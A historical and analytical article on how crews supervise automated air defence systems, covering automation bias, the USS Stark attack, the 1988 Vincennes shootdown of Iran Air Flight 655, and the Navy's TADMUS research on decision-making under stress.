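# Human-machine interaction in automated weapons since the USS Vincennes shootdown of 1988: failures and the changes in doctrine, training and design

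## How automated air defences work and how people supervise them

Human-machine interaction in automated weapons concerns how crews and machinery share the work of fighting, and the errors that arise between them. In an automated weapon system, machinery does some of the work of detecting, identifying, selecting or firing at a target. The most widespread are air defence systems, which protect ships, bases and cities against aircraft and missiles. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 states operate them. Armed forces began to treat the subject as urgent after July 1988, when the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's equipment had tracked correctly.

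Machines took over much of air defence because people were too slow for it. In the Second World War, gunners followed aircraft by hand, using sights that corrected their aim. *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (Young, 1992) explains that once radar directed the weapons, only computers could do the continuous calculations that keep a radar and a missile working together. Missiles then got faster, and after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying anti-ship missiles in 1967, navies sought defences that could react in seconds. The US Navy accepted the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for last-moment defence, at the end of the 1970s. In 1983 it deployed Aegis, which ties a ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles into one system. The US Army introduced Patriot, a ground-based missile system, in the same decade.

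### From radar contact to missile launch

The US Navy's specification for its combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, puts the work in a standard order: detection, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and weapon choice, engagement, and assessment of the result. Other services divide the sequence differently, but the steps are much the same.

The machine does almost all of the detection and tracking. A radar picks up echoes, and a computer joins successive echoes from one object into a track, the system's running record of that object. Each track has a number, position, speed, altitude and assigned identity. On a warship, the tracks appear on screens in the combat information center, the room from which officers direct the weapons.

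Identification is harder, because a radar echo does not show whose aircraft it came from. The main aid is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A correct military code is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since the transponder may have failed, the crew may have set it wrongly, or the aircraft may be a civilian one without military codes. In November 2001 a Pentagon council told the US services to strengthen their procedures for Mode 4, the encrypted military form of IFF. The ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002) was written in response, and appeared about three months before Patriot crews began shooting down allied aircraft in the Iraq war. Because IFF is often inconclusive on its own, systems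 and crews also compare a track's path and speed with known civil air routes and with the zones in which they may fire.

Next, a person or a program must judge whether the track is a threat, rank it against other threats and assign a weapon to it. The crew also consult their rules of engagement, the orders stating when and against whom they may use force. After firing, the system guides the missile or corrects the gun's aim, and radar shows whether the target is still flying. If it is, the sequence repeats from the choice of weapon.

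### Modes and doctrine statements

The mode determines how much of this a person does. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* distinguishes manual, semi-automatic and automatic assignment of a weapon to a threat. Broadly, in a manual mode the operator picks the target and the weapon, using what the machine displays. In a semi-automatic mode the operator approves what the machine proposes. In an automatic mode the machine carries out every step by itself, including firing, while the operator watches. Terms vary between systems, and Bode and Watts use "manual" for any mode in which a person authorises the launch.

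Phalanx shows why the automatic mode exists. A missile at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre a second, so a gun that reaches two kilometres has about two seconds to hit it. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) gives a reaction time of five to six seconds from first detection for Goalkeeper, a Dutch gun built for the same job. Its figures come from open sources, including manufacturers' publicity. Nobody can weigh evidence and press a button within that time, but people can choose when to switch the gun to automatic, and they can stop it.

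Patriot crews have more time to act, but a more awkward choice between automatic and human control. Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis are meant for large raids that would overwhelm human operators, and that both systems can return quickly to human control. He thinks switching back matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace.

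Aegis operators also write doctrine statements, which *Fire Control Systems*, a US Navy training text, describes as defining automatic actions for targets that meet specific conditions. A statement might cover any track that approaches from a certain direction, above a certain speed and below a certain height, without a valid IFF reply. According to *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, people insert this doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions". In an automatic engagement, people therefore make most of their judgments beforehand, perhaps hours earlier, when they choose the conditions without a particular aircraft in view.

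In peacetime, crews restrict much of this automation. Standard procedure is to configure Aegis so that an operator must give permission before it engages, according to *Trust in the Machine*, a paper by a US Navy commander (Montgomery, 2019). A key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch can also disable the missile launchers.

### In the loop, on the loop

An automated air defence system has a "human in the loop" if a person must approve each engagement, and a "human on the loop" if it proceeds with engagements unless a person stops it.

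US policy has three categories of its own, set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive first issued in 2012:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Its machinery may still find, track and rank targets and time the shot. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific target group; a type of aircraft does not.
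- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one that an operator can watch and stop, before the damage becomes unacceptable.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article, matches "in the loop" roughly to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one. The match is loose because one system can have several modes. An Aegis ship set to wait for permission has a human in the loop, but the Pentagon counts any weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous when it decides which weapons need senior review. Work offers a simpler test based on the order of events. A person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating the weapon, but activates an autonomous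 weapon before its target is chosen.

Either phrase describes a person's position but very little of what that person can do there. Bode and Watts say the usual descriptions assume that operators know enough about the situation to judge it and understand the machine's selection rules well enough to question a result. They studied air defence failures and concluded that operators often lack one or both kinds of knowledge. These are the right assumptions to test, but the study cannot show how often supervision works, because its cases are all disasters and Bode and Watts favour a treaty on autonomous weapons.

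### How supervision fails

Four kinds of failure recur when people supervise automatic equipment. Much of the reasoning about them goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not report. Reliable equipment makes it worse. Bainbridge argued that operators stop monitoring effectively once an automatic system has run acceptably for a long time, and that making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can copy down figures without taking them in. A more basic problem is that a computer weighs more factors, faster, than its supervisor can, so the supervisor cannot check the working as it happens and can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable.

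People become worse at detecting rare events during long periods of monitoring, an effect called vigilance decrement. Citing experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that a person can effectively watch a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour, however motivated they are. Alarms help, but someone has to notice if they stop working.

A crew can also be wrong about the current mode. An operator may expect the system to wait for approval when it is about to fire, or to fire when it is waiting for approval. Doctrine statements add to the danger because an Aegis ship's response depends on which statements are active as well as on the mode. The Department of Defense now requires displays that clearly show which actions operators need to perform and which the system will perform, along with feedback on the system's status. A crew under attack can still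 misread a display that meets this requirement.

The last failure is loss of manual skill. Bainbridge observed that a formerly expert operator who has spent months watching an automatic process may have become an inexperienced one. Operators also lose knowledge, since people recall best what they use often. A person who has only been watching lacks a current picture of events as well. Bainbridge noted that manual operators in process plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who must take over in seconds has no time to do this.

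Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they know how to automate, usually the routine parts of a job, and leave people the rest. In air defence, the rest includes aircraft that stray from their routes or do not answer IFF, and tracks that fit no pattern. These are the hardest cases, and automation now handles the easy ones on which crews would have practised. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people.

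Bainbridge was writing about chemical plants, and how well her argument applies to missiles depends on how much time the crew has. If operators have several minutes, they can work out what is happening and take over. If they have only seconds, the automatic response has to be reliable. Where it cannot be, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. Phalanx has only seconds against a sea-skimming missile. An aircraft 50 kilometres away and approaching at 400 knots is about four minutes off, which gives a crew some time to think, and her account of rusty, underinformed supervisors fits this slower case best.

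Bainbridge's suggested remedies include frequent practice on realistic simulators, and Aegis has had an onboard training system from the start. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, are more cautious about remedies in general. They apply her idea of irony, a solution that enlarges the problem, to training, procedures and design as well as to automation.

### Two ways to be wrong

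An air defence crew can shoot a harmless aircraft or fail to shoot an attacker. For any given quality of evidence, making one mistake rarer makes the other more common. A broad doctrine statement allows a faster reaction, but more harmless aircraft will meet its conditions; a narrow one has the reverse effect. Montgomery illustrates the danger of failing to shoot an attacker with an invented scene, in which a destroyer near a disputed reef is set to ask permission and supersonic missiles hit it before the crew can respond. Bode and Watts worry about crews shooting harmless aircraft. US policy acknowledges this trade-off. The Department of Defense wants the risk of unintended engagements reduced to "acceptable levels", and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets.

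The trade-off can be written as a rule. Let *p* be the probability that a track is hostile, *L* the loss if an attacker gets through and *H* the harm of shooting a harmless aircraft. Firing does less expected harm than waiting when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *H*.

The rule leaves out warnings, manoeuvre and the option of waiting for better evidence. But it shows how much the decision depends on *p*, which is easy to get wrong.

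Suppose that 1 track in 1,000 is hostile and that identification is right 99 per cent of the time, for hostile and harmless tracks alike. A track receives the label "hostile". Most people would guess that it is almost certainly hostile. Bayes' rule, which combines new evidence with how common a thing was to begin with, gives

P(hostile | labelled hostile) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09.

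If a system correctly labels 99 per cent of hostile tracks and 99 per cent of harmless ones, but only one track in 1,000 is hostile, then only about 9 per cent of the tracks it labels hostile are hostile. This is because the 1 per cent of harmless tracks it mislabels far outnumber the hostile tracks it labels correctly. If half the tracks were hostile, the same label would be right 99 per cent of the time.

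| Of 100,000 tracks | 1 in 1,000 hostile | Half hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile, labelled hostile | 99 | 49,500 |
| Harmless, labelled hostile | 999 | 500 |
| Hostile, labelled harmless | 1 | 500 |
| Share of "hostile" labels that are right | 9% | 99% |

In the first case, the labelled tracks include about ten harmless aircraft for every attacker, so firing on the label alone makes sense only if letting an attacker through is more than ten times as bad as shooting down a harmless aircraft. In the second case, firing is the better choice unless shooting down a harmless aircraft is at least 99 times as bad as letting an attacker through.

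Crews do not know what proportion of the aircraft around them are hostile, so they estimate it from intelligence warnings and from what has just happened to them. A crew already under fire will expect attackers. If most of the aircraft nearby are still airliners, the crew may treat a "hostile" label as 99 per cent likely to be correct when the true figure is 9 per cent.

A second check of the same accuracy would confirm 98 of the 99 hostile tracks and wrongly confirm 10 of the 999 harmless ones, so about 91 per cent of the tracks that both checks marked hostile would be hostile. This is true only if the second check is independent of the first. An officer who has seen the word "hostile" on the screen and interprets the remaining evidence to fit it will confirm all 1,098 labels, including the 999 on harmless aircraft.

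## The USS Vincennes shootdown and its inquiry, 1988

### USS Stark and the expectations it left behind

A year before the Vincennes shootdown, another US crew in the Persian Gulf made the opposite mistake. Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and both were attacking merchant ships. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the aircraft on radar as it approached. The formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with deletions, found that the crew never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure.

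The officers on watch had assumed the jet would fly past. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, an article of May 1988, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 such missions in nine months, and none had attacked a US warship. When a radar operator asked permission to send the standard radio warning, the officer in charge told him to wait. Two minutes later the jet turned towards the ship, and nobody in the combat information center noticed. An operator had switched off the audible missile alarm because it went off too easily, and the Phalanx gun was on standby.

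Navy investigators blamed the crew of the USS Stark. They concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed", as the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported. The captain, Glenn Brindel, blamed the radars and electronics, but he and his weapons officer received reprimands and had to leave the Navy.

Commanders then received new rules of engagement, which emphasised that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the rules in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), known as the Fogarty report after the rear admiral who led the inquiry. In September 1987 the US also reissued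 a notice telling pilots over the Gulf to monitor the distress frequencies and be ready to identify themselves.

By July 1988 a US captain in the Gulf had several reasons to expect an air attack. Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas during a battle with the US Navy on 18 April, Iran had since moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. The region's air traffic control centre in Oman also handled about 250 commercial flights a day, on routes that covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters. Yet of the 150 challenges that US ships radioed in the month before the shootdown, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A crew judging by those challenges would have expected almost every suspicious track to be military.

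### The seven minutes

On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on a Vincennes helicopter. The cruiser and the frigate Elmer Montgomery went after them and opened fire at 06:43 GMT. Cox (2018), director of the US Navy's history office, writes in the history *The Fog of War* that both ships had entered Iranian waters against standing orders. The admiral who gave permission to fire did not know this, and the version of the Fogarty report released in 1988 left it out.

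At 06:47 Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. Aegis detected it 47 nautical miles away (all miles in this section are nautical), and an operator labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy". The crew found no match for it in the airline timetable. The flight was 27 minutes late and, according to Cox, the room was dark and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

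The airliner's transponder answered IFF queries correctly throughout, in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. But at about 06:50 the identification supervisor saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The inquiry traced this to the design of his control unit, which showed only replies from within a "range gate", a window of distance that the operator had to move by hand. He had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the gate stayed at the airport as the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the reply could well have come from a military aircraft on the ground there.

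Aegis never attached a Mode II reply to the airliner's track. A second operator queried the aircraft again and received only a Mode III reply. But by then the supervisor had announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another crew member had typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen.

The crew began radio warnings at 06:49. Cox counts seven on the military distress frequency and three on the international one, but none on air traffic control frequencies. Fogarty thought the pilot, who was busy with the climb and in contact with the controllers, was probably not monitoring the distress frequency. The warnings were also ambiguous. They addressed an "unknown aircraft" or an "Iranian fighter" at a given course and speed, and an airline pilot who heard one could easily have thought it was meant for someone else.

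Captain Will Rogers had 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. For most of that time he was directing the fight with the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. The forward gun jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the consoles. At 06:51 the crew told the task force commander that they would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed, but told them to warn the aircraft first. An officer stood up and called out that the aircraft was possibly commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

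Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, because his crew had detected no radar signals of the kind a fighter might give off. Instead, he had the ship's fire-control radar pointed at the aircraft. A fighter would probably have carried a receiver to detect that radar, but airliners normally do not, and Flight 655 flew on.

The captain of USS Sides, another frigate nearby, had by now judged the aircraft harmless. According to Cox, he assumed that the Aegis ship had better information and kept his assessment to himself. His deference resembles automation bias, although the equipment he trusted was on another ship.

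When the airliner was about 15 miles away, the Vincennes's tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped manage the air picture, began to report that it was descending. He repeated the report whenever there was a gap on the voice circuit, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. Rogers's air-warfare adviser, who sat beside him, passed the report on without checking the readout on his own console. About 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire. He turned the firing key at 06:54. Two missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet, and killed all 290 people aboard.

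People made every decision in this sequence. Captain Rogers authorised the launch after consulting his superior, and an operator pressed the button. The ship's tapes show that Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing steadily from the runway until impact. Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied on the system's data alone, he might not have fired.

### What the crew could see

Rogers and his senior officers sat in front of four screens, each 42 inches square, that showed a map of the area. Each track appeared as a symbol with a line for its course and speed, and operators could add a short typed label. The screens could not show current altitude, and they showed the airliner's 20-mile-wide corridor as a single line. Rogers believed that airliners kept to the centre of their routes, so he considered it suspicious that this one was three or four miles off, although it was well inside the corridor.

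To find an aircraft's altitude, an operator had to "hook" its track by moving a cursor to the symbol with a trackball and pressing a button, or by typing the track number on a keypad. A small character readout on the console then listed the track's number, identity, grid position, course, speed, altitude, IFF replies, bearing and range. It gave a single altitude figure and did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. To work that out, operators had to remember the last figure and compare it with the new one, while following a voice circuit that worked so badly under heavy use that the crew kept switching to another.

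The altitudes that the crew gave in their own radio warnings were correct:

| Time (GMT) | Distance (miles) | Altitude recorded by Aegis (feet) | What the crew said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | "4,000", in a radio warning |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | "7,000", in a radio warning |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | "10,000", in a radio warning |
| 06:53 | 15 | 11,000 | Reports of a descent begin on the internal circuit soon after |
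| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | Reports of a descent continue; missiles launched |

Anyone who wrote these figures down in order would have seen that the aircraft was climbing. But the operators reading them had to send a warning, and the officers who needed to know the trend were looking at screens that did not show altitude. Rogers's own readout was set to the gunboats, and he usually left aircraft data to his operators, whom he considered better trained to read it.

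### Why the crew believed in a descent

Crowe called the altitude error "by far the most puzzling mistake". Fogarty, advised by a Navy medical team, suggested that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. In this account, once the petty officer believed that an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously made the evidence fit, which the report calls "scenario fulfillment". This would explain his growing agitation and why the F-14 label came before any talk of a descent. Fogarty also allowed that the petty officer might simply have called out falling ranges that others took for altitudes, or swapped the two figures when he read them.

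Neither idea explains why other people reported the same thing. Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, counts five people at five consoles who described a descending aircraft. She quotes a passage by the medical team, reprinted in Rogers's memoir, which calls it "highly implausible" that they would all have the same distortion. This seems to conflict with the Fogarty report, in which Fogarty claimed to draw heavily on the medical team's conclusions. General George Crist, the regional commander, also quoted a medical officer as saying that scenario fulfillment could apply. According to Roberts, the team left the ship on 7 August, ten days after Fogarty had signed his report, so the doctors may have changed their minds or disagreed among themselves.

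The "implausible" argument also assumes that the five reached their views separately, which Crowe doubted. They shared voice circuits on which one man was insistently announcing a descent, and investigators did not interview them until days later. At least one memory came from after the missiles hit. An air controller recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the tapes show the airliner passed through 33 seconds after impact, as it fell. At least three other crew members gave the same figure but placed it before or during the launch. Some of the agreement may have formed afterwards, when people who had all watched the wreck fall tried to put their memories in order.

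In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a thesis written with Rogers's cooperation, Dotterway (1992) argued that the crew had seen a real descent, but by a different aircraft. Ships in the area shared their tracks over a data link. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, while USS Sides numbered it 4131. Aegis identified the two tracks as the same aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting any operator. Another US ship then happened to assign 4474 to an A-6, a US Navy attack aircraft descending over the Gulf of Oman. As the airliner neared 20 miles, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed in the number instead of selecting the symbol, and reported an aircraft descending at about 450 knots.

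The tapes partly support this. At 06:52 someone at a fire-control console called up track 4474 for five seconds, when it was the A-6, 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two operators later remembered the approaching aircraft's speed as 445 or 450 knots, and the ship's own report to its superiors gave 445. The airliner never exceeded 385. Stress alone does not readily explain why the crew's mistaken speed matched the A-6's. Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up of track numbers, but his finding was that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, and the reused number was 4474.

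But the timing doesn't fit Dotterway's explanation well. The tapes show that track 4474 disappeared from the ship's system 40 seconds after the operator called it up, so by about 06:53:45 at the latest. Fogarty put the start of the false altitude reports at about that time. The petty officer remembered reporting a descent at 11, 10 and 9 miles, and those ranges were the airliner's. Anyone who read the A-6's data in full would also have seen a range of 110 miles. The mix-up could explain why two operators remembered a descent at around 20 miles, but it does not explain the reports in the last half minute. No one can confirm the exchange that Rogers remembered, because the tapes did not preserve what he and his senior officers called up on their consoles. Cox still accepts the track-number account.

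In July 1992 John Barry and Roger Charles made a broader charge in Newsweek, which Roberts summarises. They blamed an overeager captain and panicked crewmen, and accused the Navy of a cover-up. The House Armed Services Committee held a hearing on the shootdown the same month. Cox confirms parts of the charge, writing that Rogers had lobbied for a more active role, that other officers thought his aggressiveness had led to the situation, and that film shot aboard shows cheering and confusion. Crowe later admitted that he had been wrong to say the ship was in international waters. This helps explain why Rogers was in a gunfight under an air route, with little attention to spare. It does not explain the altitude error, and an overeager captain would probably not have held his fire at 20 miles when he already had permission to shoot.

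A combination of causes seems most likely. The misplaced range gate led to a false identification of the aircraft as an F-14, and the reused track number may have prompted the first reports that it was descending. A frightened petty officer then kept repeating that it was descending, and the one officer whose job was to assess his reports did not look at the readout.

The importance of the altitude is also disputed. Crist thought that the report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because even without it the aircraft would still have been unidentified, close and silent, and the crew would still have assumed it was hostile. If Crowe was right, a better display would probably not have saved the airliner, and the label "assumed enemy" did more harm than the misread altitude.

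### Recommendations and hearings

Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement. His other proposals, and the responses to them, were as follows:

| Subject | Recommendation | Documented response |
|---|---|---|
| Displays | Give the large screens an option to show altitude; look into making the IFF gate follow the selected track; find out why the voice circuits failed under load | Crowe also asked for an "ascending" or "descending" indicator and for vital data on the large screens; the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, announced display changes |
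| Training | Write a fleet-wide guide to identifying aircraft in crowded skies; fly some target drones on airliner routes in missile exercises; review the training of IFF operators | Crowe recommended passing this to the Navy for action |
| Stress and selection | Study combat stress in ships like the Vincennes; consider a psychological profile for their operators | Crist proposed a stress-management programme; Carlucci announced psychological testing of Aegis operators |
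| Crew organisation | Strengthen the post of the officer who coordinates the ship's air defence; relieve the captain's air-warfare adviser of radio duties | Crowe added that a senior officer should confirm important reports, such as a change of altitude |
| Air traffic | Reroute airliners, or have them cross the Gulf above 25,000 feet; tell Iran that lower aircraft would be suspect; quote an aircraft's IFF code in radio warnings | Crist rejected the message to Iran, as the international aviation body was already handling the matter, and judged the Navy's own revised warning adequate |

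Quoting the IFF code was a simple and promising idea, because a pilot knows the four digits air traffic control has assigned to the flight. Crist rejected it without discussing that advantage.

Most of the responses in the table were promises. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported Carlucci's announcements in August 1988. The announcements show what the Pentagon meant to do, but not that any ship received a new display or that any operator took a psychological test. The steps recorded as completed in 1988 were smaller. The Navy's command in the Gulf issued the revised warning, and Carlucci ordered the withdrawal of a letter of censure that Crist had sent the air-warfare adviser for failing to check his information.

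Nobody else faced discipline, and Cox notes that Rogers received a medal, the Legion of Merit, at the end of his tour. Brindel's failure to defend the Stark had ended his career. Whatever the merits of each case, other captains could see that the Navy had punished a failure to defend a ship more severely than a mistaken shootdown.

Congress held two hearings that autumn. Fogarty appeared before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 8 September. On 6 October five psychologists testified to a House panel for the American Psychological Association. They said predictable failings of human judgment under stress, compounded by complex technology, had clearly contributed to the shootdown. Richard Nisbett told the panel that such errors "can be anticipated" and that procedures could make them rarer or less serious, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). Richard Pew said people make more mistakes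 when they have to switch tasks before finishing the first one, and Robert Helmreich thought the crew should have double-checked.

The psychologists gave sound general advice but no new evidence about the ship. Roberts points out that they relied on the Fogarty report and its endorsements. Fogarty had written that stress "may have played a major role", and after the hearing people treated this possibility as a finding. The psychologists also asked for more money for research on decisions under stress, and Congress authorised a programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, that shaped the Navy's work in the 1990s.

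### Crew or design

Critics objected that the Navy had excused the equipment by blaming the crew. Time made this objection in its headline, *Blaming Men Not Machines*, when the findings leaked in August 1988. Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, treated the shootdown as a failure of control in large, complex military systems. Congress's auditors had also criticised how the Navy tested Aegis. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* quotes Congressman Denny Smith as saying of their report that crews had "never been stressed realistically during operational tests". The Vincennes's crew had practised picking out hostile aircraft among civil traffic, but never during a real gunfight.

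The Navy maintained that Aegis had worked, and Crowe wrote that it "performed as designed" and had collected accurate data. He added that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft, which remained a matter for human judgment. He attributed the shortage of time to geography, since no radar could give much warning of an aircraft taking off from an airfield so close to the ship.

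All of this is true, but it does not answer the critics, who objected to the design. The IFF gate stayed behind when the aircraft moved, the screens the captain was watching did not show altitude, and the system reassigned track numbers without notifying anyone. All three features worked as designed. The first two contributed to the crew's mistakes, and the third may have. Crowe partly conceded the point when he asked for more "human engineering" of the displays. Fogarty went further in a less noticed opinion, writing that the Navy's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones were designed mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could often reach further and react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target. In 2024 USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class, shot down a US Navy fighter.

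## The US Navy's response in the 1990s: stress research, new displays and further accidents

Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), the research programme that followed the 1988 hearings, ran for about nine years and aimed to improve warship crews' training and displays. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) traces the programme to both the Stark disaster and the Vincennes shootdown. The two crews had made opposite mistakes, so the researchers had to help crews judge aircraft more accurately rather than simply make officers quicker or slower to fire.

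Green (1994) writes in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* that earlier programmes had concentrated on giving officers more time by processing and displaying information faster. Faster displays would have done little to help the Vincennes's crew, whose consoles already showed the airliner's correct altitude. The TADMUS researchers studied how officers used the information they had, and took advice from people who had commanded ships. In *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) thank a Will Rogers for his help, but do not say whether he was the Vincennes's former captain.

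### Recognising a situation

The TADMUS researchers turned to "naturalistic" theories of decision-making, which psychologists had developed by studying experienced people at work, including fire crews and emergency room staff. According to these theories, experts seldom compare options. They recognise a situation as familiar, remember what usually works and quickly check that it would work again. Under textbook decision theory, an officer would instead list the possible actions, choose and weight criteria, score every action and pick the one with the highest total. Nobody could do this in the few minutes Rogers had on the Vincennes.

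Hutchins and colleagues describe two ways in which an officer works out what an aircraft is doing. In feature matching, the officer compares its speed, height and course with remembered patterns, such as those of a routine patrol or an attack. If the facts conflict or some are missing, the officer may construct a story to explain them. Hutchins and colleagues also summarise an earlier analysis of 14 real incidents, which identified 103 such judgments by senior officers in Aegis combat information centers. About 87 per cent came from feature matching and the rest from stories. The officers also made 80 decisions about what to do, and compared several options in only 5 per cent of those decisions.

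These figures show how officers decide, but not how often they are right. The Vincennes crew mistakenly thought they recognised an attacker. In *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, a chapter in the book that collected the programme's results, Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998) objected that theories of recognition explain little about new or ambiguous situations. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, cite an experiment in which experienced naval air-defence personnel showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief. If officers mostly rely on recognition, they also need a way to notice when they are mistaken.

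### The simulated combat information center

*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) describes the early trials in a simulated combat information center, which the researchers built from six networked personal computers, a control station and a large screen. The six computers were stations for the captain, the tactical action officer (who directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf), the air-warfare coordinator, the tactical information coordinator, the identification supervisor and the electronic warfare supervisor, who interprets other craft's radar signals. Crew members used headsets to talk to each other and to role players, who spoke for helicopters, airliners and the admiral.

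The scenarios were set in the Persian Gulf and lasted about half an hour. Aircraft of uncertain nationality approached the ship, ignored its warnings and eventually flew away. The scenarios ended this way because crews in real encounters often don't learn what the pilot intended. Scoring was difficult because there was no right answer at the end, so the researchers had to judge the steps each crew took to reach its decisions.

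An observer noted 148 errors by ten trial crews. In 33 cases, the largest group, crews lost awareness of the overall situation, and in another 21 nobody acted on information that a crew member had passed on. In one scenario, crew members several times gave the number of a neutral track when they meant a hostile aircraft. Dotterway suspected a related mix-up of track numbers on the Vincennes.

The researchers then tested six pairs of experienced officers, each acting as captain and tactical action officer, in four simulated scenarios. Hutchins and colleagues counted errors that could cost lives or cause serious political embarrassment. The average was 14, with a range of 9 to 22, and the officers took only half of the actions that the rules of engagement required. Most of the errors were omissions, such as doing nothing to defend the ship when an approaching aircraft was close enough to fire,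 so the officers behaved more like the Stark's crew than the Vincennes's. They wrongly engaged an aircraft only twice. Both were Mirage fighters, and the error was skipping identification or warnings before firing, not necessarily the decision to fire.

### Training against stress and poor coordination

The programme produced several kinds of training. In stress exposure training, trainees learn how stress affects people, practise techniques for controlling it, and then use them in increasingly demanding exercises. This method was the closest to the programme's name, but it was not included in the final selection. In a 1999 plan, *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith calculated that all the training methods together would take about 12½ hours, more than the Navy's school for surface warfare officers could spare. A review had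 counted 35 learning objectives for decision making, 31 for teamwork and 11 for managing stress. Johnston and colleagues kept the first two subjects and dropped stress management.

*Distinguishing the Communication and Coordination Differences Between Superior and Good Teams* (Sperry, 1995) describes another experiment, which tested whether crews could learn to coordinate better under pressure. Sixty people, all but one military officers, formed 12 teams of five. Each team went through one high-stress and one low-stress scenario before the training and another two after it. Four teams had no coordination training. Four learned to notice signs of stress in each other, help overloaded colleagues and pass on information before anyone asked for it. The other four learned the same skills, and their tactical action officers also gave the team regular summaries of the situation.

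Green concluded that the training had significantly changed how well the teams performed, but he found no conclusive evidence that the level of stress affected performance. Sperry, analysing the same experiment, found that teams communicated and coordinated less well in the high-stress scenarios. The two results are compatible, because a team can communicate less effectively without its overall score falling. The high-stress and low-stress scenarios differed mainly in the number of contacts on the screen, so the experiment tested the effect of workload and provides little evidence about how crews perform when they are afraid.

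Sperry also compared the best four teams with the worst three. The best had better teamwork and more confidence in their tactical action officers, which seems to support training in teamwork. However, the same observers scored both teamwork and performance, so they may have rated a crew's teamwork generously after watching it do well.

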